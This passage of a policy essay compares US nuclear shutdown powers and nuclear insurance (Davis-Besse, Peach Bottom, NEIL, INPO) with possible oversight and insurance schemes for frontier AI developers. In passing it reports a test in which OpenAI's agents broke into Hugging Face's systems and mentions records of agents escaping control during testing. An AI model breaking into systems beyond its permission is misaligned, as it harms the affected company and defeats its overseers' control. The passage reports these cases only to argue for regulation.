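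The NRC's staff thought this too late. On 21 November the agency's executive director sent the commissioners a draft order to shut the plant by the end of the year (Travers, 2001, *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01*). All six other reactors of the same make had cracked, leaking tubes, and three had the more dangerous kind of crack. FirstEnergy had not examined 24 of Davis-Besse's 69 tubes at its last inspection, because boric acid deposits from the cooling water hid them. The staff thought it "highly probable" that the reactor was already leaking in breach of its licence.

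The NRC never issued the order. At the end of November, after a public meeting with the agency, FirstEnergy promised to shut down the reactor by 16 February and inspect every tube, according to an NRC account of the agreement. It also promised to run the reactor slightly cooler and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if necessary. The NRC accepted. The new shutdown date was almost exactly halfway between the dates the agency and the company had wanted.

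After the shutdown, workers cleared about 900 pounds of boric acid from the lid and found three cracked tubes. Next to one was a hole the size of a pineapple, where acid had eaten through six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained, and it had begun to bulge and crack. GAO concluded that the core would probably have melted if the lining had burst and the backup systems had then failed.

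The NRC's inspector general found that the staff had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the expense of an early shutdown, and that the agency seemed to want absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. The NRC's chairman rejected both findings in Meserve (2003), *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*. He wrote that the staff had agreed unanimously that a short delay raised no significant safety concern, that the cracks turned out to be no worse than they had predicted, and that nobody at the agency had known about the hole. He also denied that the NRC needed absolute proof. The staff had planned to base the shutdown order on a potential hazard, and would have had to confirm a leak only if they had based it on a breach of the leakage limit.

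GAO was more critical, describing a "Catch-22" in which the NRC wanted proof of a leak before closing the plant but could get that proof only by closing it. The NRC had no guidance for deciding when to shut a plant and used its procedure for amending licences instead. GAO's consultants found that the NRC's risk estimate was too low, and even that estimate exceeded the level the NRC normally accepts. The NRC nevertheless rejected GAO's recommendation to write specific guidance for shutdowns.

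GAO had the better argument about how the NRC made its November decision, although Meserve was right that nobody could fairly judge that decision by a hole discovered in March. The NRC had drafted the order because nobody could say how badly the tubes had cracked without looking. Running the reactor a few degrees cooler reduced the strain on the tubes but gave the NRC no information about their condition.

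An order would have forced FirstEnergy into an expensive unplanned outage, and the staff might have had to defend their evidence at a hearing. A negotiated shutdown date avoided both. The threat of an order brought the shutdown forward by six weeks. But a regulator that is reluctant to carry out its threat has to offer the owner something in return for cooperation, and at Davis-Besse it allowed seven extra weeks of operation. An AI regulator would also be tempted to negotiate. OpenAI's reported revenue for 2025 works out at about $35 million a day, and officials would want to be very sure of a disputed test before using it to stop that income.

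### Two years shut without an order

The NRC kept Davis-Besse closed by agreement. On 13 March 2002, within days of the discovery, it sent FirstEnergy a confirmatory action letter. The letter recorded the company's agreement that it needed the NRC's approval to restart the plant (NRC, 2004). It also listed six commitments, such as finding the cause of the damage and checking the rest of the cooling system for damage. That August the NRC added a checklist of further problems to resolve.

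On 8 March 2004, the NRC allowed the Davis-Besse nuclear plant to restart (*Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*, 2004). The approval came with a binding order requiring outside assessments of the plant every year for five years, including its safety culture (whether staff and managers put safety ahead of production).

In a July 1988 briefing released with Gutierrez's memo, the NRC listed seven reactors that needed its permission to restart because of serious weaknesses. Two were at Peach Bottom, and the other five were at Pilgrim, Browns Ferry and Sequoyah. Peach Bottom was the only operating plant that the NRC had ordered to close, so the owners of the other five reactors must have shut them down without such an order. Counting orders therefore greatly understates how often the NRC's power has kept reactors shut down.

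FirstEnergy's outage cost $600 million, according to ISHN's *NRC seeks $5.45 million fine*. The NRC's *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005) announced a fine of less than 1 percent of that amount. The company paid another $28 million in a settlement with the Justice Department that barred it from passing the penalty on to customers, according to The Vindicator's *Nuke plant owners agree to $28M fine*.

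Part of the $5.45 million was for giving the agency false and incomplete information. In January 2006 the NRC accused four people, three of them former managers, of deliberately misreporting how thoroughly the company had cleaned and inspected the lid. A regional official said the agency would have closed the plant immediately if it had known about the leak.

### What would AI need?

The NRC's power to shut down a plant depends on a licence, inspectors on site, agreed technical limits and an owner who can be made to bear the loss. AI development has only partial equivalents of these.

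The licence matters most because it determines what happens when nobody acts. If the NRC isn't satisfied, the reactor stays off, and the owner must make the case for restarting. No US law requires a licence to train or release a frontier model, though some proposals would, so a model stays available until someone finds the authority to stop it. In the EU, too, the Commission has to make the case for withdrawing a model. Lutnick's letter briefly put Anthropic in a position similar to a reactor owner's, but only for access by foreigners.

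A reactor licence also covers operating the reactor, whether or not anyone buys the electricity. An equivalent licence for AI would have to cover training, testing and use by the developer's own staff. A licence to sell models would not have covered the test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The NRC stations inspectors at every operating plant and raises most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. No government is known to have permanent inspectors inside an AI developer. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model, and Anthropic has agreed to let US officials test some models before release, but occasional tests show little about how a company works day to day.

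Permanent inspectors can miss things too. In 2000 the resident inspector at Davis-Besse saw pictures of rust and boric acid on the reactor lid and didn't realise what they meant. The NRC considered the plant's operator, FirstEnergy, a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. At Peach Bottom the decisive information seems to have come from an allegation rather than the inspectors' rounds. California already protects AI safety staff who report violations, which may be the closest thing AI has to the nuclear system's use of allegations. Their reports would be more useful if they went to an official who could act on them within a week, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom.

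AI oversight is weakest in its technical limits. Davis-Besse's licence allowed no leakage through the reactor's pressure boundary, so the owner could not argue that a small leak was acceptable. AI developers mostly write their own thresholds, and OpenAI's framework gives no figure for how well a safeguard must work. Even an exact limit is of little use if nobody can measure compliance. The leaks at Oconee came to less than a gallon a year, too little for the plant's instruments to detect. An AI regulator would have the same problem if tests failed to bring out a model's full abilities.

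Peach Bottom offers a more promising model, because the NRC needed to know only whether the operators were awake and did not have to measure anything about the reactor. An AI regulator could require a developer to run dangerous tests only in sealed environments and to have someone respond to every security alert within a fixed time. OpenAI already has a voluntary rule that staff should pause an activity unless they can rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. An inspector could check compliance from the company's logs without determining how dangerous the model was. Such rules would catch a careless developer, but not a careful one whose model was too dangerous to release.

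Philadelphia Electric could bear the loss of its reactors for two years because it bought replacement power from other companies and its customers could not easily switch suppliers. The reactors were still valuable when they restarted. A frontier model would be obsolete after two years, and its users could switch to a rival in an afternoon. Even a short suspension is therefore a severe penalty for a developer, and a regulator would have to review restart applications within weeks, or every suspension would amount to a permanent ban.

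Large developers can afford a suspension of a few weeks, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but they might not be able to pay for a catastrophe. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines whether AI developers are "judgment-proof", meaning that they have too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause, which limits how much they can lose. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, also finds that competition for market share distorts how developers divide their research spending. A developer that expects to lose its customers if it stops, and can lose no more than its assets if it continues, has a stronger reason to resist a shutdown than Philadelphia Electric had.

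## How nuclear insurance disciplines operators

A private insurer can't order a US reactor to shut down, but it can withdraw an operator's cover, which may give the NRC a reason to act. Federal rules require every operator to have cover for harm to the public and for cleaning up its own site after an accident. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the operators own, supplies all the insurance they buy to meet the clean-up rule. It has linked their cover to membership of INPO, the industry body that criticised Peach Bottom's owner in 1988. This route to a shutdown is slow, and the NRC makes the final decision. The requirement that every operator help pay for a serious accident at any plant probably has more effect than the threat of losing cover.

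### What an operator must insure

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Price-Anderson Act* that Congress wanted to guarantee money for victims and to attract private companies that feared enormous claims. The act therefore requires operators to have cover, but also limits the industry's liability.

An operator buys $500 million of liability insurance for each site from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. The average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident causes more than $500 million of damage to the public, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess. They pay nothing towards it until an accident happens.

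| Required cover | Amount | Who pays after an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Liability, first layer | $500 million per site | American Nuclear Insurers |
| Liability, shared layer | Up to $158 million per reactor, about $15 billion in total | Owners of all 95 reactors |
| Surcharge, if the shared layer may not be enough | Up to $7.9 million per reactor | Owners of all 95 reactors |
| On-site clean-up | $1.06 billion per site | NEIL |

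With the surcharge, an owner can owe up to $165.9 million per reactor, and the total available to victims rises to more than $16 billion (Congressional Research Service, 2025). An owner pays at most $24.7 million per reactor in any one year, so insurers would need more than six years to collect the full charge. If the money runs out, Congress decides whether to provide more.

The NRC added the clean-up requirement after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, because it worried that an owner might not be able to pay to make a damaged reactor safe. Section 50.54(w) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance per site, or whatever amount private insurers generally offer if that is less. After a serious accident, the owner must spend the money on stabilising the reactor before decontaminating the site.

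These figures may change. Plants licensed under a newer set of NRC rules can carry a smaller amount based on their own estimated clean-up costs, according to eCFR's *Insurance required to stabilize and decontaminate plant following an accident*. The NRC is also rewriting most of its other rules and had nearly finished proposing the new versions by September 2026, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*.

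### Paying for someone else's accident

Suppose an accident at one plant causes $5 billion of damage to the public. The plant's own liability policy pays the first $500 million. The owners of the 95 reactors pay the other $4.5 billion, at about $47 million per reactor. A company with one well-run reactor on the other side of the country owes about $47 million, and a company with 20 reactors owes about $950 million.

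The owner of the plant that had the accident also owes only $47 million towards this excess. If it had spent $1 million a year on better training and so cut the annual chance of the accident by one in a thousand, the industry would have saved an average of $4.5 million a year, but the owner's share would have been only about $47,000. On this charge alone, the owner has no reason to pay for the training, while the other operators have a strong reason to make it do so.

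The owner has other reasons to be careful, since an accident could destroy its reactor, but the other operators can't rely on that. Philadelphia Electric had two valuable reactors at Peach Bottom, and its managers still tolerated staff sleeping on duty. An accident could cost the rest of the industry much more than the shared charge if the public turned against nuclear power or the NRC closed similar reactors.

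### How INPO puts pressure on operators

The operators founded INPO after Three Mile Island to inspect one another. It began with an annual budget of $11 million, according to Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other plants, visit each site and rate it from 1, the best, to 5. INPO tells the operator the rating but does not publish it.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of INPO, Joseph Rees argues that the industry learned from Three Mile Island that one badly run plant could ruin every operator. He describes private meetings at which chief executives learned how INPO had rated each other's plants. An executive with a poor rating had to face colleagues who might have to pay for his mistakes and who knew enough about reactors to see through excuses.

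The industry Rees described was unusually close-knit. At the time, US operators mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they could share safety lessons without helping a direct competitor, and an operator could not easily move its business elsewhere. Peer pressure would probably be weaker among companies competing for the same customers.

### What NEIL can demand

Operators must report their clean-up insurance to the NRC every year. One of these reports, *Nuclear Insurance Protection* (Hyde, 2007), includes the policies for the South Texas Project, a plant with two reactors, and shows how NEIL has used INPO's judgements. The policies ran from October 2006 to October 2007, and NEIL may have changed its terms since.

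The plant's main policy did not require a good INPO rating, but if INPO put the plant in Category 5, the operator had to tell NEIL within seven days and pay an additional premium. If the operator failed to do this, NEIL did not have to pay claims, so hiding a bad rating could have cost the operator up to $500 million under that policy.

An operator could also lose its INPO membership and stay insured. If INPO suspended or cancelled the membership, the operator had five business days to tell NEIL, and the policy ended automatically if NEIL had not heard by then. An operator that met the deadline kept its cover at first. NEIL's board could then cancel the policy on 60 days' notice, as it could any policy, but the main policy did not oblige it to.

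NEIL could also inspect the plant. If its representative found a dangerous machine, he could ask the operator to take it out of service at once. He could also ask the operator to correct poor maintenance or replace unqualified staff. If the operator refused, NEIL could immediately suspend its cover for any accident that resulted from the refusal. For example, an operator that kept running a pump NEIL thought unsafe might have to pay for the damage if the pump exploded, but would still be covered for an unrelated fire.

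An operator could dispute such a decision through mediation or a review by senior people from the industry, and then binding arbitration. The policy described the relationship between NEIL and its members as "cooperative rather than adversarial". Only NEIL could restore suspended cover, and the operator remained liable for its share of other members' losses even while its own cover was suspended.

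That share was up to ten times the annual premium, or $19.6 million for the South Texas plant's main policy. Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine's *Nuclear power insurers ratings are affirmed* also reports that NEIL can charge members ten times their annual premium. NEIL's members therefore share the cost of damage to each other's plants as well as harm to the public. NEIL employs nuclear engineers who work with operators to prevent losses.

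Insurance can make people less careful because someone else will pay, a problem economists call moral hazard. NEIL's policy reduced this problem by leaving many of the costs of neglect with the operator. It did not cover corrosion, damage that developed over time, loss of use or losses caused by a government order. NEIL would therefore not have paid to repair the hole that acid gradually made at Davis-Besse, or to replace the income the plant lost while it was shut. It would have been liable only if the weakened steel had caused a separate, sudden accident.

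### From lost cover to a closed plant

An operator that loses NEIL's cover does not automatically breach its licence. Section 50.54(w) requires it to take "reasonable steps" to obtain insurance at reasonable cost, or to show the NRC that it has equivalent protection. If its cover falls below the minimum, it has 60 days to take all reasonable steps to restore it.

Suppose INPO expels an operator for ignoring repeated warnings, and NEIL's board decides to cancel the operator's policy. The cancellation takes effect after 60 days, and the operator has another 60 to try to replace the cover, which no other company currently sells. The operator could offer to set aside $1.06 billion of its own money, but few owners would want to leave that much idle. It could also argue that it had done everything reasonable and that nobody would insure it. The NRC would probably not accept this argument from a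 company that had lost its insurance through its own conduct.

The NRC could then find that the operator had broken a condition of its licence and order it to shut down. If nobody acted early, this would take at least four months. By comparison, the NRC closed Peach Bottom one week after hearing that staff there were sleeping on duty. If the NRC learned why INPO had expelled the operator, it could issue an immediate order on safety grounds without waiting for the insurance to lapse, and INPO's reasons might be better evidence for that order than the missing policy.

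The NRC has a more explicit power over liability insurance. Under eCFR's *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*, it "may suspend or revoke the license" of an operator with inadequate cover. At least 30 days before its policy ends, an operator must show that it has renewed the policy or has other acceptable protection. Here too, the operator may use its own money if the NRC agrees that it has enough.

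The rules are strictest for an operator that won't pay its share after someone else's accident. The NRC can pay on its behalf and take a legal claim over all its property until it repays the NRC. If the operator can afford to repay but has not done so within 120 days of being told to, the NRC "will take appropriate steps to suspend the license for 30 days". It can later end the licence. A company could therefore lose the right to run a safe reactor because it refused to help pay for an accident at another plant.

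It is unclear whether NEIL has ever cancelled an operator's cover because of poor safety, or whether INPO has ever expelled a member. The threat could influence operators even if nobody has carried it out, because most would want the insurance whether or not the law required it. The South Texas plant had $2.75 billion of property cover, more than two and a half times the legal minimum. Its owners, including the cities of San Antonio and Austin, would have had a lot to lose if NEIL had withdrawn it.

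Cancelling the cover would also cause problems for the other operators, who own NEIL. They would face the consequences if a badly run plant kept operating without enough money to clean up after an accident. They therefore have good reason to put private pressure on the plant first, or to ask the NRC to intervene.

### The nuclear clause in ordinary insurance

By a nuclear exclusion, insurers usually mean a clause that leaves nuclear accidents out of an ordinary policy, not a refusal to cover a nuclear operator. According to the NRC, all ordinary property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents because the Price-Anderson scheme covers those claims. If a reactor accident contaminated a family's house, they would claim from that scheme because their home insurer would not pay. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear insurers advanced living expenses to families who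 had left the area, and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

This clause is meant to keep nuclear risk out of policies that insurers have priced for fires and burglaries. It puts no pressure on any particular operator, because it applies equally to people who live near the best plant and the worst, and it doesn't affect what either operator pays.

### Do premiums make plants safer?

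Insurers can reward a safe plant by charging it less. Trout explains that American Nuclear Insurers inspects each site and gives it an engineering rating, which can add to its premium. He cites research by John Gudgel showing that these ratings tend to agree with the NRC's reports and with a safety index compiled by INPO. This suggests that the insurers can tell good plants from bad ones, though some of the agreement is expected because the rating has included a plant's record with the NRC. The agreement also doesn't show that higher premiums led plants to improve.

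*Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power* (Gudgel, 2023) treats nuclear insurance as a partnership between the federal government, private insurers and power companies. This makes the insurers' own effect hard to measure. If a plant improves after a bad year, its managers may have been responding to the premium, to INPO, to the NRC or to the cost of repairs.

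Premiums probably contributed little to discipline, because a shutdown could hurt an operator far more financially than a higher premium. When the first layer of liability cover was $160 million, a plant's rating could cut its premium by up to 20 percent or raise it by up to 30 percent. The average premium for a site with one reactor was $1.1 million in 2025, so a 30 percent increase would add $330,000 a year. Davis-Besse's shutdown cost its owner more than twice that amount every day.

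Trout's better evidence concerns how well insurers judge the overall danger. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once every 400 years of reactor operation. The leading government study at the time had estimated once every 20,000 years. Later analysis of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. That is impressive, but the 1981 study came two years after Three Mile Island, so the premiums may partly have reflected that accident. Insurers also charge extra for uncertainty, so premiums overstate the risk they expect.

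An insurer's independent estimate could still be useful to a regulator. If an insurer with money at stake had given the NRC a much higher estimate of the risk at Davis-Besse, NRC staff might have found it harder to accept a later shutdown date. But insurers would have to share their estimates, and they would need enough money at stake to estimate the risk carefully. Trout notes that, adjusted for inflation, American Nuclear Insurers has not substantially raised its maximum cover since 1957.

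### The limits of the arrangement

The cap on liability weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. Suppose an operator could install equipment that would reduce the damage an accident causes from $100 billion to $50 billion. The industry would owe a little over $16 billion either way, so the equipment would not reduce what insurers and other operators pay on claims from the public. They would benefit only if it also protected the reactor or made the accident less likely. The $50 billion in savings would go to victims and taxpayers, who have no seat at INPO.

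An operator that has already lost its reactor has little more to lose financially from further harm to its neighbours, so the law can't leave the most severe accidents to insurance. Defenders of the cap can still reasonably argue that private companies might not have built reactors without it, and that an operator's own losses are a strong deterrent.

INPO's secrecy is harder to judge. Operators are more willing to admit mistakes to people who will not publish them, and an inspector who hears about a near miss can warn every other plant. But people who live beside a plant in Category 5 may never learn its rating, so they can't press the operator to improve or ask why INPO has not done more. Public ratings would add that pressure, but operators might then argue about the rating instead of fixing the plant.

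Some critics think INPO is too lenient, but Jack Devanney, who writes a newsletter about nuclear power, complains that it cares only about safety and has no reason to weigh the cost of its demands. He points out that INPO belongs to the plant owners rather than the insurers, and argues that the big utilities control it and don't welcome new competitors. If he is right, a body like INPO could be strict with everyone and still favour its largest members, because they can most easily afford the paperwork.

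The most serious limitation is that this private system depends on the NRC. The NRC requires the insurance, and NEIL's policy for South Texas allowed it to suspend cover without notice if the NRC ordered a reactor to shut down. In that case the insurer would be following the regulator. Peach Bottom suggests that it would have been a mistake to replace the NRC with a private safety body reporting to insurers, as *Reason* proposed around the time of INPO's founding. By Rees's account, INPO had warned Philadelphia Electric about the plant for years with little success. INPO's critical report to the company's board came more than nine months after the NRC had shut the plant down.

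## Insurance and industry self-policing for AI

No law makes insurance a condition of deploying an AI model, so a developer that loses its coverage can still release its next model. A nuclear operator that loses its insurance, by contrast, may eventually lose its right to run a reactor. Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, and the leading developers have struggled to buy as much coverage as they want. One proposal would require these developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through an insurer they own jointly. Such an insurer, or an industry body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), could put pressure on a careless developer, but rivals that agree to hold back a model risk an antitrust suit.

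### What insurers now leave out

Many businesses have some insurance for AI by default, because their policies don't mention AI and so don't exclude it. If a shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products and the fumes injure her, the shop's general liability policy might pay, much as it would if she had slipped on a wet floor.

Insurers are now closing this gap. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related risks, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI:

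- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel, from a general liability policy.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for a company's products and completed work.

The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", as quoted in Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. This definition would cover every frontier model. WR Berkley's "absolute" exclusion applies to other kinds of policy, including those that protect directors and professional advisers. It removes coverage for any claim arising from anyone's use or development of AI, according to the trade newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence.

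Nobody seems to know how many policies contain these clauses. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that insurers were filing more requests to use them by July, but a Verisk executive who helped write the forms could not say how many insurers had adopted them. Some insurers may prefer to charge extra to cover AI, since a policy with a broad exclusion is harder to sell.

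All these clauses exclude a type of risk rather than a particular developer. Like the nuclear clause in home insurance, they treat the careful and the careless alike. They mostly affect businesses that use AI. A shop without cover might use its chatbot less, or ask the developer to promise to pay for any harm. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus discloses some promises of this kind with no upper limit.

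An AI exclusion in a developer's liability insurance for its own directors could have more influence on a release. This insurance pays when someone sues directors personally over their decisions. Directors who knew it would not cover a claim about AI might ask harder questions before approving a model that fell short of the company's safety framework.

### Specialist cover and AIUC-1

Other insurers see a new market. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling cover, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. If a tool answered 95 percent of questions correctly when the insurer assessed it and its accuracy later fell to 85 percent, the policy could pay for the resulting losses.

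The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, links insurance to a safety standard, AIUC-1, which sets requirements for AI agents in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. A company that sells an agent has it tested, fixes the failures and gets a certificate, which helps the company get insurance. The tests recur every quarter, so an agent that becomes less safe could lose its certificate, and its seller might then lose its insurance.

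This is the existing AI arrangement that most resembles NEIL's inspections of nuclear plants. But companies join voluntarily, and one that fails can keep operating without the certificate if its customers don't mind. The standard also deals mainly with failures that worry business customers, such as an agent leaking personal data or issuing refunds it shouldn't. A certificate for a customer-service agent provides little evidence about whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon.

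### Why losing cover would not stop a release

The leading developers have far less insurance than they might need. In 2025 OpenAI had perhaps $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). PYMNTS reported that another source had told the Financial Times the true figure was "significantly lower". That year Anthropic agreed to settle authors' copyright case for $1.5 billion, five times the higher estimate of OpenAI's cover. Anthropic's insurance did not pay the whole amount.

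*OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (Dey, 2025) quotes an executive at the insurance broker Aon as saying the industry lacked "enough capacity for (model) providers". OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money instead, possibly in a "captive", an insurer that a business owns to cover itself. Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026, warns that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026).

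Existing policies would probably not pay for such an incident anyway. Trout considers it almost certain that they exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. An insurer therefore can't threaten to withdraw a developer's catastrophe cover, because the developer has hardly any.

Large developers can also pay for many losses themselves. Trout estimates that commercial insurers would cover at most about $20 billion for one company. In 2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could have survived a liability of that size, but he thought it might bankrupt OpenAI or Anthropic unless investors provided more money. By October 2026 Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), so $20 billion would take about 15 percent of its cash. But it had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing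 power, so it could not treat all that cash as a reserve for accidents.

Losing ordinary cover would still inconvenience a developer. According to Trout, developers can hardly sell to large businesses without general liability and cyber insurance. An uninsured developer might lose those contracts while the public kept using its chatbot. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Frontier AI Auditing* that governments buy from frontier developers only if they have explicit cover for AI risks. A developer without that cover could still release a model to everyone else.

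### A requirement to insure against catastrophe

Trout instead proposes a legal requirement but warns against making it too broad. If lawmakers made thousands of AI companies buy $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, insurers would compete to sell cheap policies, exclude the worst risks and do little to prevent accidents. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives (insurers they own), which would have no reason to challenge them.

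His preferred law would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and only to specified catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a high financial rating, and it could not use a captive insurer, meaning one it owns. The policy could not exclude weapons of mass destruction or infrastructure failure. Even if the premium were 10 percent of the limit, that cover would cost $200 million a year. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about $90 million a day, so it could pay that premium with less than three days' revenue.

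The premium alone would therefore not make a developer suspend deployment. The insurer would have to influence how the developer works, and Trout's account of when insurers succeed in doing this gives several ways to test whether an AI insurer could.

Insurers usually enter a new market by selling small policies and learning about losses from the claims. AI-related lawsuits rose by 137 percent between 2024 and 2025, the broker Gallagher found, according to Insurance Journal. But most so far have concerned matters such as intellectual property, privacy and discrimination, so they are almost no help in estimating the chance of a catastrophe. An insurer would have to work out how a disaster might happen, as nuclear insurers do, and near misses would be its best evidence. If an insurer could demand OpenAI's records of losing control of its agents during testing, it might learn more from them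 than from many copyright claims.

Insurers also need to turn the evidence into a price. Trout finds that they have done fairly well with dangers they recognised but could not measure precisely, such as nuclear accidents, and badly with dangers they had not considered, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long business closures of the Covid-19 pandemic. AI catastrophe now belongs at least partly to the first group, because developers and governments have described many ways it could happen.

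Setting a different price for each developer is harder. Trout discusses an objection from Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that insurers have struggled to tailor prices for cyberattack coverage and will struggle again with AI. Insurers would probably base premiums on things that are easy to check, such as a company's size and its customers' industries. Trout replies that even a crude premium would make risky activity more expensive, so developers might do less of it. This is plausible, but a crude premium would not enforce a safety framework. If two developers of equal size paid the same premium and only one kept its safety promises, the other would save money by breaking them.

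Insurers that can't adjust premiums to reflect a company's safety practices can still require those practices as a condition of coverage. Cyber insurers often refuse to cover companies that don't use multi-factor authentication. This works because the measure is known to help and is easy to check. Few safeguards against catastrophic misuse meet both tests, and auditors can't yet fully verify what developers tell them. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, the highest of which would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

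Insurers also need to gain more from preventing harm than from helping a client avoid blame. American courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. Trout concedes that an insurer covering every developer could then benefit from keeping the industry's standards low. It might also advise clients to keep fewer written records, which would deprive regulators of evidence. He therefore favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Lawmakers would have to adopt that rule as well as the insurance requirement.

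The last difficulty is that losses could be very large and many could happen at once. A fire in one factory doesn't usually start fires in others, so an insurer can pay for it with premiums from the rest. But a flaw in one widely used model could harm thousands of businesses on the same day, and rival models trained in similar ways might share it. Trout accepts that nobody can insure against human extinction, but he hopes that precautions against smaller catastrophes would also make the largest less likely. That is reasonable for some dangers, such as stolen model weights, but it is far from certain to hold for all of them.

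AI does poorly on most of these tests today. Trout's best reply is that a government agency would know just as little. But an agency can sometimes act without a precise estimate of the risk, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom.

### The case for a mutual insurer

Trout doubts that ordinary insurers would offer the cover he wants to require. His conversations with insurers suggest that a few might sell up to a few hundred million dollars of it at very high prices, but that the market would probably fail for cover well above $500 million. He recommends that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear operators did with NEIL. If they refused, the government could compel insurance companies to provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

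Cover from a mutual should cost less because its members would receive any surplus. Developers employ most of the people who understand frontier models and could lend some of them to the mutual as inspectors. A mutual that insured the whole industry could also afford to pay for safety research, since no competing insurer could copy the results and undercut it. Trout notes that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers improving safety involve mutuals.

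Suppose five developers form a mutual insurer, and one member's model causes $2 billion of insured damage. If they share the loss equally, each pays $400 million, so the other four have a good reason to inspect that member beforehand. But they also compete with it. If they refused to cover its new model because the safeguards were weak, they would gain its customers while it improved them. An outsider would find it hard to tell a genuine safety objection from an attempt to delay a rival. Nuclear operators had much less of this problem because they served separate territories.

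The mutual's power to force a suspension would depend on the law behind it. If the penalty for lacking cover were a fine, a rich developer could pay it and carry on. If the law barred uninsured developers from offering frontier models, the mutual could in effect suspend a model by cancelling the policy, and no official would have to prove that the model was dangerous. Trout wants insurers to make developers more careful while development continues. He writes that it would be a "pyrrhic victory" if all AI development halted because nobody would insure it.

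### What the Frontier Model Forum can do

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes technical guidance and supports safety research. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats against them and worrying capabilities.

This resembles one part of INPO's work, which is passing lessons from one company to the rest. The Forum has not announced any power to inspect a member, rate its safety or delay a release. It could presumably expel a company, but the company would lose only access to shared information, which it does not need to run a model. INPO's judgements matter because insurers and the NRC can act on them.

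AI developers have a motive to police one another. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could have consequences for Anthropic too (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry also recognized that an accident at one company could harm the others.

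BBB National Programs, a nonprofit that runs self-regulation schemes for American business, argues in *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) that accountability usually requires standards, transparency and independent evaluation. It has an interest in promoting such schemes, but its work on advertising shows how a private body can get results without enforcement powers. If an advertiser won't take part or ignores a ruling, it can refer the case to the FTC. A similar body for AI could refer a developer that broke its own framework to California's attorney general, who could sue.

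Brundage and colleagues propose a body to supervise AI auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of listed American companies. The body would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This would address the lack of standards for the White House accord's external audits. The body would discipline auditors who approved bad work, but a developer could still release its model after an honest, damning report.

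### The antitrust obstacle

An industry body with real power over releases would have to deal with the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. It prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among rivals to delay their products might well do so.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

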